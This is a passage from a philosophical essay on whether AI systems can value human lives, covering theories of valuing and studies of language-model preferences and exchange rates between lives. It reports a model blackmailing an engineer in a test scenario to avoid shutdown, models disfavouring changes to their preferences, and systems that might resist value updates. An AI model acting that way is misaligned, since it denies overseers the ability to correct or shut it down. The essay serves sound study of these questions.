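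If some of a system's concepts are alien, it could be difficult to give it rules. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Cappelen and Dever point out that engineers can't give this exact rule to a system that has no concept of injury or harm. They suggest two ways to deal with alien content. In "bridging", people look for a concept of their own that corresponds well enough to the system's, much as someone who hears "ouch" can treat it as a report of pain. In "integration", people learn to use the system's concept themselves. Inventing a word for whatever makes a red light on the system flash isn't enough, because people could use the word without understanding what the system had detected.

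Bridging seems more practical for protecting lives, because it doesn't require an exact match. Suppose the pool system has no concept of a human being but has one that applies to anything that will soon need air. It would protect swimmers, and probably dogs, but it would ignore a man bleeding on the tiles. The manager could discover this problem by staging an accident beside the pool, without first working out how to translate the system's concept. Cappelen and Dever's conclusion that people must settle whether a system's content is alien before they can even think about alignment is therefore too strong.

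## Valuing as distinct from wanting

Suppose the pool system has a lasting desire, and the desire is about the swimmers rather than the screen. It may still not value their lives, because it may want them alive only as a means. A death would close the pool, and perhaps all the system ultimately wants is for the pool to stay open. If a closed pool counts as 0 and an open one as U(open), the strength of its preference for a swimmer's survival is

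U(open) × [P(open | the swimmer lives) − P(open | the swimmer dies)]

If the rules change so that a death no longer closes the pool, the two probabilities become equal and the preference disappears, even though the swimmer is in just as much danger. Kubala (2017) offers a general test in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*. Someone who values a thing only as a means would give it up without a sense of loss if they could get the same benefits another way.

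An agent might also prefer people's survival for its own sake but apply that preference only when asked to compare outcomes. Given a choice between a summer with one drowning and a summer with none, it always chooses the summer with none. But when it plans repairs, it doesn't consider whether a loose drain cover might trap a child. Someone who valued lives would see a reason to fix the cover without being asked to compare deaths.

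### Wanting to want, and caring

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis proposed that values are roughly what people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Defining valuing as believing something valuable would make this account circular, so he defined it as desiring to desire something. By this definition, an addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it.

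A protective AI system could in principle meet Lewis's condition if it has desires at all. Researchers might tell it about a planned update that would make it indifferent to swimmers, and see whether it tries to keep its present aim. A verbal objection would be weak evidence, since companies train models to describe themselves as caring. The desire to desire also must not be a means to something else. Someone offered a prize for developing a passion for stamps may want to want stamps without valuing them. A system that did meet the condition would be harder to correct, because it would have a motive to resist any update it expected to weaken its concern for swimmers, even if the engineers had good reasons for the update.

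In *The importance of what we care about*, Frankfurt (1982) adds a condition about time. Rousse explains in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt* that a desire has "no inherent persistence" and may last only a moment, whereas people who care about something look ahead and think of themselves as having a future. They also identify with what they care about, so harm to it is a loss to them. Frankfurt's later book *The Reasons of Love* describes caring partly as a commitment to one's own desire. Someone who cares about swimmers would try to revive the desire to protect them if it began to fade.

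A chatbot that answers one question and then stops can hardly do this. An agent with a memory has a better chance, since it might notice that its plans have given less weight to the deep end over the past month and correct them. As with the party planner, a stored sentence about the goal isn't enough. Identification is the hardest part to establish. When someone drowns, the agent's goal is less well satisfied, but it isn't clear that the agent has lost anything. Frankfurt thought caring was more a matter of will than of feeling, so it might be enough for the agent to give up other goals for this one and organise its plans around it. But it would be odd to say that an agent identifies with a goal if a user can talk it into playing a character who lacks it.

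### Belief, emotion and reasons

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) describes valuing as a combination of attitudes. People who value swimmers' lives believe those lives are valuable. They tend to feel emotions that depend on the situation, such as fear when a child goes under and relief when she comes up, and they feel that these emotions are merited. They also treat facts about the swimmers as reasons when they decide what to do.

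Believing that something is valuable is not enough to value it. Kubala cites Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of someone who judges the Icelandic sagas valuable but has no emotional investment in them. People have limited time and feeling, so they can value far fewer things than they can recognise as valuable. A chatbot could likewise believe that every human life is precious but have no emotional investment in anyone.

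Kubala argues that believing something valuable isn't necessary for valuing it either. He imagines Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time. During the 2008 European Cup, Rafael starts watching matches in Munich pubs, learns about the German players and is upset when Germany loses the final. His disappointment seems appropriate to him, yet when someone asks whether following football is worthwhile, he still says no. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable. Rafael might value only the excitement of the tournament, though that would be harder to maintain if he kept following football afterwards. If Kubala is right, whether a chatbot values human life depends less on what it says or believes about the worth of life than on how it responds when a life is at risk.

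A protective system could meet Scheffler's condition about reasons, and researchers could test for it by looking at decisions that seem unrelated to protecting people. For example, they could check whether the risk to swimmers affects which chlorine the system orders or how many children it admits for a birthday party. Scheffler also finds a nearly conceptual connection between valuing something and wanting to preserve it, and a system that reliably protects people at least acts as if it wants to preserve them.

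The emotional conditions are more difficult. The system might have a state that functions partly as fear does, interrupting other tasks, directing attention to the child and fading once she is safe. But Scheffler requires a susceptibility to experience emotions, and a system that isn't conscious experiences nothing. Kubala presents Scheffler's conditions as necessary for valuing something for its own sake. In the 2012 lectures, though, Scheffler says only that valuing "normally" involves them, so an unusual being might be able to value things without emotion.

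### Respect and amounts of value

In 1785, Immanuel Kant distinguished between having a price and having dignity. Something with a price can be exchanged for an equivalent, but nothing is equivalent to a person. On this view, respecting people is different from assigning each of them a large amount of value. An agent that cared only about total value would have to conclude that nothing had changed if one child died and another, equally happy, was born. In an essay republished by the website Brewminate, David Velleman discusses the related idea that it makes sense to care about a person's good because one appreciates the person's own value.

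One of Scheffler's thought experiments also suggests that people don't value humanity by adding up the good and bad in human life. He asks readers to suppose that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. This would end all love and creativity, but also all torture and misery. Scheffler thinks few people would "do the sums" to decide whether to welcome the news. He admits that people might just assume the bad consequences outweigh the good ones, but he doesn't find this very plausible.

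The pool system might be able to save ten people later by letting one man drown and using the footage to improve its alarms. A system that only minimises deaths would let him drown, while one that respected him would refuse to use him in this way. Engineers could train a system to refuse, but Kant also cared about motives. He describes a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, not because it is right. A system that refuses only because raters penalised the alternative is like this shopkeeper. To meet the Kantian condition, it would have to refuse because the man is a person, and treat this as ruling out using him, however many lives that would save.

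The Kantian view has its own difficulty explaining why it matters how many people are saved. A lifeguard who can reach either one swimmer or a group of five should presumably go to the five. Kantians can agree, but they need a reason other than the greater total value of five lives.

### Whether valuing requires feeling

Scheffler's emotional conditions suggest an argument that no present AI system can value human lives:

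1. Valuing something involves being disposed to have emotions about it.
2. Having an emotion involves feeling something, such as distress or joy.
3. Only a conscious being can feel anything.
4. So only a conscious being can value anything.
5. AI systems are not conscious.
6. So AI systems cannot value human lives.

The third premise is true by definition if feelings are conscious experiences. The fifth is widely accepted but unproven. Someone might reject the second by counting any state that plays the role of fear as fear, even if nobody feels it. The most interesting question is whether valuing requires emotion.

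David DeGrazia offers some support for the view that valuing requires feeling. He imagines angels who are conscious but have no feelings, and who do certain things simply because doing them is right. Because the angels don't care emotionally whether they succeed, he doubts that they have anything at stake, or even that "values" is the right word for what they have.

Chalmers describes a similar case and draws the opposite conclusion. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (Shepherd, 2024) quotes his account of Vulcans, conscious beings who experience no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering and are named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They may still want to advance science, help those around them or build a family, and according to Chalmers "they value and pursue the goals all the same". If Vulcans are possible and Chalmers describes them correctly, valuing doesn't require feeling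 and the first two premises can't both be true.

One objection is that Vulcans are impossible, because any mind capable of such projects would have at least mild feelings, such as curiosity or a sense of effort. Shepherd agrees that human thought is full of such feelings, but points out that people have little trouble making sense of desires that aren't conscious. Another objection is that Chalmers stipulates that Vulcans value their goals, which DeGrazia would deny.

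A hypothetical Vulcan lifeguard dives in when a child goes under, fixes the drain cover without being told, and would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to swimmers. If a child dies, she doesn't grieve, but she judges that something irreplaceable is gone and spends months finding out what went wrong. She meets Lewis's condition, much of Frankfurt's, and Scheffler's condition about reasons. It seems more natural to say that she values the children's lives in an unusual way than that she doesn't value them. If so, the argument fails as stated, because it links valuing to consciousness only through feeling.

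Vulcans are conscious, so this doesn't show that a being without consciousness could value anything. They see the child in the water and consciously judge that she is worth saving. To test whether valuing requires consciousness, we have to imagine a being that lacks consciousness too. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imagined being that is physically or functionally identical to a human but has no experiences. Shepherd considers zombie Vulcans, who have the same plans as Vulcans but experience nothing. A chatbot that isn't conscious is closer to a zombie Vulcan than to a Vulcan, so someone could accept that Vulcans value human lives and still deny that the chatbot does.

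Luke Roelofs argues that Vulcans "value things from within" their conscious perspectives, and that the motivation involved in having interests requires consciousness, though not pleasure or pain. He also argues that empathy with an ordinary zombie would be a mistake, because zombies claim to have feelings they don't have. Shepherd replies that zombie Vulcans needn't be deluded in this way, since they could ask others to take account of their plans and values without claiming to feel anything. He finds no good reason why desires and judgements without emotion should have to be conscious.

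Declan Smithies argues that a state can play a role in rational thought only if its subject can introspect it, and that introspection requires consciousness. Shepherd answers that a system might have a capacity that works like introspection without being conscious, and that people's unconscious beliefs and intentions already seem to support rational inferences. These replies weaken the case for requiring consciousness, but imagining zombie Vulcans can't settle the matter, because anyone who thinks that things can matter only to a conscious subject will say that zombie Vulcans only behave as if they valued things.

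### Protection without valuing

Perhaps a system can protect people well without valuing them. A lifeguard who works only for the wages may be as quick and careful as one who loves children. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning AI systems with standards appropriate to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. For a system that monitors a swimming pool, they might include how quickly it must raise the alarm and when it must call an ambulance. A system could meet such standards without emotions, respect or a desire to desire anything.

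This is a good reply to the claim that safe conduct requires valuing. But wages and written standards protect people only in the situations they cover. If nobody has mentioned drain covers, the system must still recognize that a loose one matters. It must also keep protecting swimmers when doing so no longer serves its other goals. Engineers may therefore want the system to have some parts of valuing, especially the persistence and the disposition to see reasons, even if they have no use for the emotions.

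### Preferences as a stand-in

Research on value alignment seldom addresses these distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. Some form of utility maximisation was used in 87 per cent, and only 9 per cent based values on principles. The preferences usually came from rankings of alternative replies, as in posttraining, made by human raters or sometimes by another model.

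The figures describe only one part of the field. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cited four influential ones, most of them about training models on human preferences or feedback, so preferences were likely to dominate. The reviewers also had to interpret what they read. Their rate of agreement was 86 per cent on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, 75 per cent on whether it defined values, and only 53 per cent on whether its description of values was "thick" (situated in a social context) or "thin". Still, the assumption is common outside research too. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, reports that most widely used AI systems rest on the idea that a system that follows people's preferences will also follow their values.

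Leaving values undefined isn't always a mistake. Engineers don't need a theory of value to make a chatbot refuse to help poisoners. Some of the reviewed papers also acknowledge their limits. One says its method aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the company's raters and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

Replacing values with preferences loses information, however. Suppose two pool managers each choose a plan in which a swimmer lives over one in which she dies, but one values her life and the other is worried about his licence. A record of their choices would not show this difference, though the second manager might choose otherwise if his licence were safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of values. Calling a lifeguard negligent, for instance, both describes what he did and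 criticises him for it. A ranking of outcomes records that a drowning is worse than a rescue, but not that the lifeguard owed the swimmer more care.

Preferences can also be brief. On a hot afternoon, a manager might prefer to leave the gate unlocked so people can come and go, though she would be horrified to learn that a toddler could wander in. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value" that would let AI systems distinguish enduring values from passing preferences and apply those values in new areas. A system with such a model might lock the gate, or at least ask her about the risk to toddlers before leaving it unlocked.

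The same gap affects how researchers interpret an AI system's choices. A model that always picks the outcome with more survivors has shown a preference about lives. To find out whether it values those lives, researchers would also have to vary what the survivors are useful for, and test whether the model considers danger to them when nobody has mentioned it.

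## Tests of how language models value human lives

Preferring one outcome to another is only part of valuing, but it is the part researchers can most easily measure. They ask a language model which of two outcomes it would prefer, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and look for a pattern in the answers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 models this way and concluded that language models have coherent values of their own, some of them alarming. They reported, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. "Utility engineering" is their name for studying and changing such values.

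### From choices to utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, introduced them as observations about the state of the world, and asked which implied state it would prefer. The model had to reply with just "A" or "B". Since the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked each question in both orders and combined the results.

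Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers needed a method that allows for some inconsistency. A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, treats the appeal of an outcome as a quantity that varies around an average. If μ(x) is the average for outcome x and σ(x) measures how much it varies, then

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )

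Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Its value is one half when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as x's average rises further above the other. A program searches for the values of μ and σ that best match the observed choices, and μ(x) is the fitted utility of x.

A program can find best-fitting numbers, or utilities, for any set of choices, so the test is how well they fit. They fit the choices of more capable models better. These models also rarely preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest did so in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. The utility of a gamble was close to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

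An interpretationist about desire can count this as evidence that the models want some outcomes more than others, because one set of utilities predicts many of their choices. The evidence is weaker if desires are dispositions to bring things about, since nothing in the prompt suggests that answering "A" will make A happen. A representationalist would want to find the utilities inside the network. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict them from the activations. The probes hardly worked in a small Llama model, but their predictions nearly matched the fitted utilities in a large one. Researchers would still have to edit the activations to show that the model uses this information when it chooses. On the hedonic theory, these results matter little, because a choice between two letters doesn't reveal any pleasure.

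Two of the experiments bear more directly on valuing. In one, the outcomes formed short stories, such as one in which Bob has a 70 per cent chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20 per cent chance if he doesn't. Larger models tended to rate the earlier events, such as Bob working hard, as if they mattered only for what they led to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. The same design could test whether a model prefers a swimmer's survival only because a death would close the pool.

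The other experiment described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes would be reversed. Larger models tended to rate such a future lower when their current preference was stronger. One would expect this if the models met Lewis's condition for valuing something, which is desiring to desire it. But here too the models only chose between descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues accept that the result doesn't show current models resisting changes to their values.

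### How many lives for one

To compare lives, the researchers varied how many people were saved from a terminal illness and which country they came from. For each country X, they fitted a curve to the utilities of saving N people:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

The number b_X is the utility of saving one person, and a_X determines how quickly utility rises with the number of people saved. Because the curve is logarithmic, going from 10 people to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10.

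An exchange rate comes from finding the numbers of people at which two curves give the same utility. If countries X and Y have the same slope a, the number of lives in X that are worth one life in Y is

N = e^[(b_Y − b_X) / a]

If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on how many people are involved.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.5 for both countries, and b is 0.2 for X and 1.0 for Y. Saving one person in Y then has a utility of 1.0. Saving N people in X has the same utility when 0.5 ln(N) + 0.2 = 1.0, so ln(N) is 1.6 and N is about 5. The model would therefore value saving five people in X about as much as saving one in Y.

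An exchange rate of 5 sounds more extreme than the choices behind it. If σ is 0.5 for every outcome, the same invented model would choose ten people in Y over ten people in X about 87 per cent of the time. The rate also depends heavily on the slope, a. If a were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the choices between equal numbers of people would stay the same, but the rate would rise to about 25. A high rate can therefore mean that a model hardly responds to the number of people, rather than that it cares very little about those in X.

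Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It would also trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

Surveys of people can produce strange exchange rates for the same reason. In a study from the early 1990s, people said they would pay about 80 dollars on average to save birds from drowning in ponds of oil, whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. A logarithmic curve fitted to these answers would have a slope close to zero, so even a slight preference for one kind of bird would turn into an enormous exchange rate.

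### What the question was asking

The model must choose which state of the world it would prefer, but the prompt does not specify what happens to the people in the other option. A model might therefore interpret the question as being about which piece of news is more welcome. News that someone in Nigeria has been saved from malaria is good, but the same news about someone in the United States might also be a sign of an outbreak, because malaria is rare there. Someone could consistently prefer the news from Nigeria without thinking that Americans matter less.

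A critic suspected that models often read the question in this way, and reran the experiment with the researchers' code, adding to each option what happened to the other group. For instance, one option was that 600 Christians were saved and 500 Muslims died, and the other was that 500 Muslims were saved and 600 Christians died. This should have made no difference if the models had understood the original question as the researchers interpreted it. The rankings remained, but most of the difference between groups disappeared. GPT-4o traded 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life with the original wording and 1.7 with the new wording, and the rate for Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

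The lead researcher replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world against an assumed background, so wording that implies a different state may well produce different utilities. He also thought that prompts about terminal illness avoid the problem with malaria, because people die of terminal illness everywhere. He accepted that a model has no single utility function, and said that exchange rates were much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering. He compared the answers given without reasoning to people's quick judgements, and those given after reasoning to their considered ones.

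The reply makes it reasonable to keep calling the answers preferences, but it weakens the claim about the value of lives. If the original question was about background news, its answers don't show how many Americans GPT-4o would let die to save one Japanese person. Spelling out that saving one group meant losing the other should not have changed the rates so much if this was already clear. People who think of desires as dispositions to act should prefer the reworded question because it states what depends on the choice, and its answers give much weaker evidence of bias.

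People's answers depend on wording too. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When the same programme was described as leaving 400 people to die, only 22 per cent chose it. It would have been a mistake to conclude that the respondents had no preferences about deaths, or to calculate a precise exchange rate from either version.

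### Choosing while writing something else

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or put the questions after long passages of computer code. None of these changes gave the model a reason to answer differently. Three papers from June 2026 went further, and the first changed the task the model was doing when it chose.

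Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between outcomes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama, could write out some reasoning before choosing. The 50 outcomes covered human lives, money, animals and the future of AI. This experiment and a similar one on opinions about 15 countries produced over 1.2 million choices in total.

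The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 61 per cent of them moved significantly up or down between at least two tasks, and those about human life were among the less stable. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing one death ranked below preventing AI self-modification for six of the seven world regions. This was true for two regions when it was writing a video script and for none under the other three conditions.

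Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much exchange rates varied. They set the utility of "no change" at zero, divided one outcome's utility by another's, and compared the largest and smallest of the five ratios. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89, so a life could be worth nearly twice as much money in one kind of writing as in another.

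These figures are not directly comparable with the ten-to-one rate for American and Japanese lives, which came from the numbers of people at which two curves met. They also exaggerate the typical change, because they compare the largest and smallest of five ratios. Between any two tasks, the ratio for the median pair differed by a factor of about 1.55. Still, changing the writing task had a larger effect than superficial changes. In the experiment on countries, changing the task significantly altered 37 per cent of the comparisons for the larger Llama model, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing.

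The models may have been choosing what suited the text rather than changing their preferences, as someone writing a Reddit post for a client might pick the option that Reddit users would like. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations. If the models were choosing what suited the text, the preferences belong to the author the model is imitating, and the "neutral" condition, which produced some of the most distinctive rankings, may be just another role.

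An interpretationist could still say that these models want lives saved more than they want money, because they show that preference whatever they are writing. But their behaviour as a whole doesn't support attributing to them a desire with one exact exchange rate. If desires are dispositions, the finer preferences are at best dispositions to make certain choices in a particular setting. A representationalist would need to know whether the same internal state guides the choice in every task, which a probe trained only on neutral questions can't establish. People's preferences would probably also shift between tasks, such as drafting a hospital budget and writing a sermon, but without a human comparison we can't tell whether they would shift as much.

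### Making an outcome better by steps

If a model has coherent preferences and prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each outcome, they prepared three worse versions and three better ones. One such series might run from a medicine that slightly eases a symptom to one that cures the disease. They used a separate AI model to check that each series was in the right order and discarded those that failed.

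They then compared each step with 30 other outcomes, asking each question 20 times. If p₁ is how often the lowest step beats a particular rival and p₇ is how often the highest step does, a coherent model should give

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

On average, the models kept to this order in only 59.5 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 10.1 per cent for a base model without post-training to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet the models could identify the better step when they compared two from the same ladder directly, choosing it 97 per cent of the time.

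The test is strict, since a drop from 0.50 to 0.48 between two steps counts as a failure. Most of the curves still rose overall, and a curve that never falls fitted them well, with an average R² of 0.93. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that always chose the outcome on the ladder, even in its weakest version, would have a curve that never falls and would therefore pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had unusually flat curves, which may partly explain its high score.

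Reasoning helped more reliably than size, at least within one family of models. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 41 to 59 per cent and its smallest version's from 25 to 58 per cent. The medium-sized version did better than the largest one with or without reasoning. This doesn't fit Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with capability. However, smaller models are often trained using larger ones, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. Reasoning lowered the score of GLM-4.5, a model from a different family, from 80 to 71 per cent.

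The models were most consistent about life and species. With reasoning, they kept the order in 89 per cent of these cases, compared with 39 per cent for personal freedom. This is some evidence that they respond to what makes an outcome good for living things. However, Ajayi and colleagues left out categories whose outcomes could vary only in quantity, so the result does not show whether a model is consistent when it weighs ten lives against one.

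Suppose a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, but prefers B to an improved version of A. On a dispositional view, it is hard to say that the model wants the feature that makes A good. An interpretationist can tolerate some reversals like this, as we do in people, and would find the models' preferences about life easier to interpret than their preferences about freedom. On a representationalist view, the reversals may mean that the model has no stored value that produces its answers, and that it responds to each pair of outcomes separately.

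People fail similar tests. In a 1998 study by Christopher Hsee, people who saw only a dinner set of 24 intact pieces offered more for it than other people offered for a set with the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one. Like the models, people judged correctly when they compared the options directly, but not when they judged each one separately.

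### Working for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred, as we would expect of someone who wanted those outcomes. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models, using outcomes such as saving people of a particular nationality or religion, saving animals or adopting a policy. The choices were coherent, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of those set aside for checking.

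Each model then wrote persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. In the prompt, the task was described as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry was the best. That outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which version each came from.

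The pieces written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The size of the gap in utility made no difference, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better work than a competition with no outcome attached. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not help either.

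Prompts that stressed the importance of performing well improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the resulting pieces won 77 per cent of the time. Telling a model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" also helped, though less. So the absence of an effect was not because the judges couldn't detect differences in quality or because the models were already working at their limit.

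This result is hard to reconcile with a dispositional account on which the models want the outcomes they choose. According to the prompt, better work would improve the chance of saving lives, and the models were able to produce better work. A defender could say that the models did not believe the sponsor's promise. But they did take into account what the prompt said winning would lead to, because their work was worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful than when there was no cause. Alternatively, companies may train assistants to give every client the same effort, as a good translator would. But a translator who already gave every client their best work would improve little if told to try harder.

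An interpretationist would find it more useful to explain the writing by a desire to do what the prompt asks than by a desire to save people of a certain nationality. For a representationalist, a state that affects one-letter answers but not a relevant essay lacks an important part of the causal role of desire. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the method doesn't find desires that motivate models the way animals' desires motivate them. They add that models may also lack the feelings that go with motivation in people. This is more speculative, because on the hedonic theory a person can want something, and be delighted when it happens, without working for it.

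People would probably show some effect, but perhaps a smaller one than their survey answers suggest. In a 2018 experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, online workers alternately pressed two keys as many times as they could in ten minutes. They pressed about a quarter more when each hundred points earned a cent for the Red Cross than when they received no extra pay, but raising the donation to ten cents made almost no further difference. Zhou and Ackerman's test might therefore find little effect in people too if it compared a large good with a small one. It should find an effect in people if it compared a good cause with none, but the models failed that version as well.

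Other evidence suggests that fitted utilities affect some of models' behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Donation advice is close to the original test, since both involve saying which outcome is better. A refusal is closer to action, because the model withholds its help. On a dispositional or interpretationist view, these results could support the claim that models have desires that operate only in certain kinds of situation. The results also matter for safety, since a chatbot that slightly favours one nationality could redirect a lot of money through its advice, even if it never tries harder at tasks that benefit that nationality.

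Mazeika and colleagues tried to change these preferences by training a small Llama model to make the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which AI characters based on American census data discussed each question and voted. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 42 to 80 per cent, but these questions had the same form as those in training. Because the preferences have limited reach, researchers would also have to check the model's donation advice and refusals to find out whether the training had changed more than its answers to such questions.

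## Whether alignment depends on AI systems having thoughts

Engineers can check a model's donation advice and its refusals without deciding whether it wants anything, and many would say that alignment needs no more. Worley argued the opposite in *RFC*, concluding that efforts to align an advanced AI system should assume it has a mind. The five-step argument against giving AI systems human values starts from the claim that they have no thoughts. Worley leaves open whether they have thoughts and asks which assumption is safer to build on.

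### Worley's argument

Worley is writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning a system about as capable as people across most tasks, and expects the outcome to be either very good or catastrophic. A researcher who rejects a scheme that would have worked wastes some effort. A researcher who trusts a scheme that then fails may cause a disaster. Worley calls the second mistake a false positive and thinks researchers should accept many mistakes of the first kind to avoid one of the second. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

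1. Engineers can influence a system without a mind only by changing its algorithm or shaping its behaviour.
2. They can also influence a system with a mind by engaging with how it understands the world and what it values.
3. Algorithmic and behavioural methods work whether or not the system has a mind, but methods that engage with its understanding fail if it has none.
4. So, other things being equal, it is safer to assume that the system has no mind.
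5. But behavioural methods fall to Goodhart's law, and algorithmic ones are too complex for people to get right.
6. So alignment has to rely on methods that assume a mind, despite the risk.

In the discussion under the post, Worley explained that having a mind meant being the subject of intentional phenomena, which is close to having thoughts in the modest sense. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), Worley's paper that grew out of the post, uses the word "conscious" instead. The change matters because evidence that a network represents a child in a pond supports the assumption that it has a mind in the earlier sense, but gives little support to the assumption that it is conscious.

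The claim about complexity comes from early AI, when programmers tried to hand-write the rules for manipulating symbols and could never write enough of them. That is a good reason not to write human values as code, but it is a weaker objection to training, which also changes a system's algorithm but doesn't require anyone to specify the result line by line. The paper drops the claim and argues that Goodhart's law defeats algorithmic methods too, because engineers keep whichever changes look best to them.

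### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Worley gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the government paid a bounty for every rat's tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

Worley combines the law with a second effect, the optimizer's curse, which needs no cheating. Suppose a test of safety gives each system a score M, which is its true safety V plus a random error ε:

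M = V + ε

The system with the highest score probably scored that high partly because of error in its favor. If 100 systems were equally safe and the errors in their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-scoring system would on average look about 25 points safer than it was.

Worley infers that algorithmic and behavioural methods will reliably produce systems that depart from human values. This doesn't follow from the curse alone. If the systems differ in true safety and both V and ε follow a normal distribution, the expected safety of a system with score M is

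μ + [σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_ε²)] × (M − μ)

where μ is the average safety, σ_V is the spread of true safety and σ_ε is the spread of the errors. If the two spreads are equal, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Choosing the best-scoring system therefore still helps, although developers will be too confident in it. Matters get worse if a few errors are enormous, or if the system can influence its own score, as the rat catchers could.

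Training a model to do well on a test can make its score less informative about the model's conduct elsewhere, and developers have run into this problem. Anthropic found that some of its models would blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on scenarios much like the test lowered the rate of bad conduct on the test but did not improve results on separate audits. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also acknowledges that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

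Goodhart's law also gives no reason to prefer methods that engage with a mind. Someone who reasons with an AI system about the value of life can judge whether the reasoning worked only from the system's words, conduct and activations. If they keep whichever argument produces the most convincing agreement, they are selecting for agreement that looks convincing, whether or not the system has come to value life.

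### The commenters' replies

Worley's two examples of methods that engage with a mind were de Blanc's procedure for translating an agent's goal into a new model of the world, and Stuart Armstrong's paper on changing an agent's values. A commenter objected that both would work just as well, or as badly, on a system without a mind, because "ontology" and "values" in these papers are "suggestive words for math", much as "learning" is in reinforcement learning. The computer in the Game of Life was meant to illustrate this. It has an ontology and values in the mathematical sense, and nobody needs to credit it with a mind.

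Worley answered that people read ontologies and values into systems like the letter-counting program, which hides how the systems actually work. That may be a fair warning about using those words, but it doesn't make the examples stronger. De Blanc's agent finds its translation by comparing probabilities, and the calculation comes out the same whether or not the agent understands anything. Worley conceded that the post perhaps needed to do more to show that mind-based methods were feasible, but maintained that the argument was about likelihoods, with evidence against mindless methods and only speculation against mind-based ones. The commenter replied that researchers had taken small but solid steps with mindless methods, such as studying inputs designed to fool a network, and had made no comparable progress with mind-based ones.

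Another commenter set the argument out in steps and found an unstated premise, which Worley accepted: mind-based methods must be more likely to succeed than the others. Let p be the probability that the system has a mind, b the chance that mind-based methods work if it does, and a the chance that mindless methods work. Since mind-based methods fail without a mind, the premise requires

p × b > a

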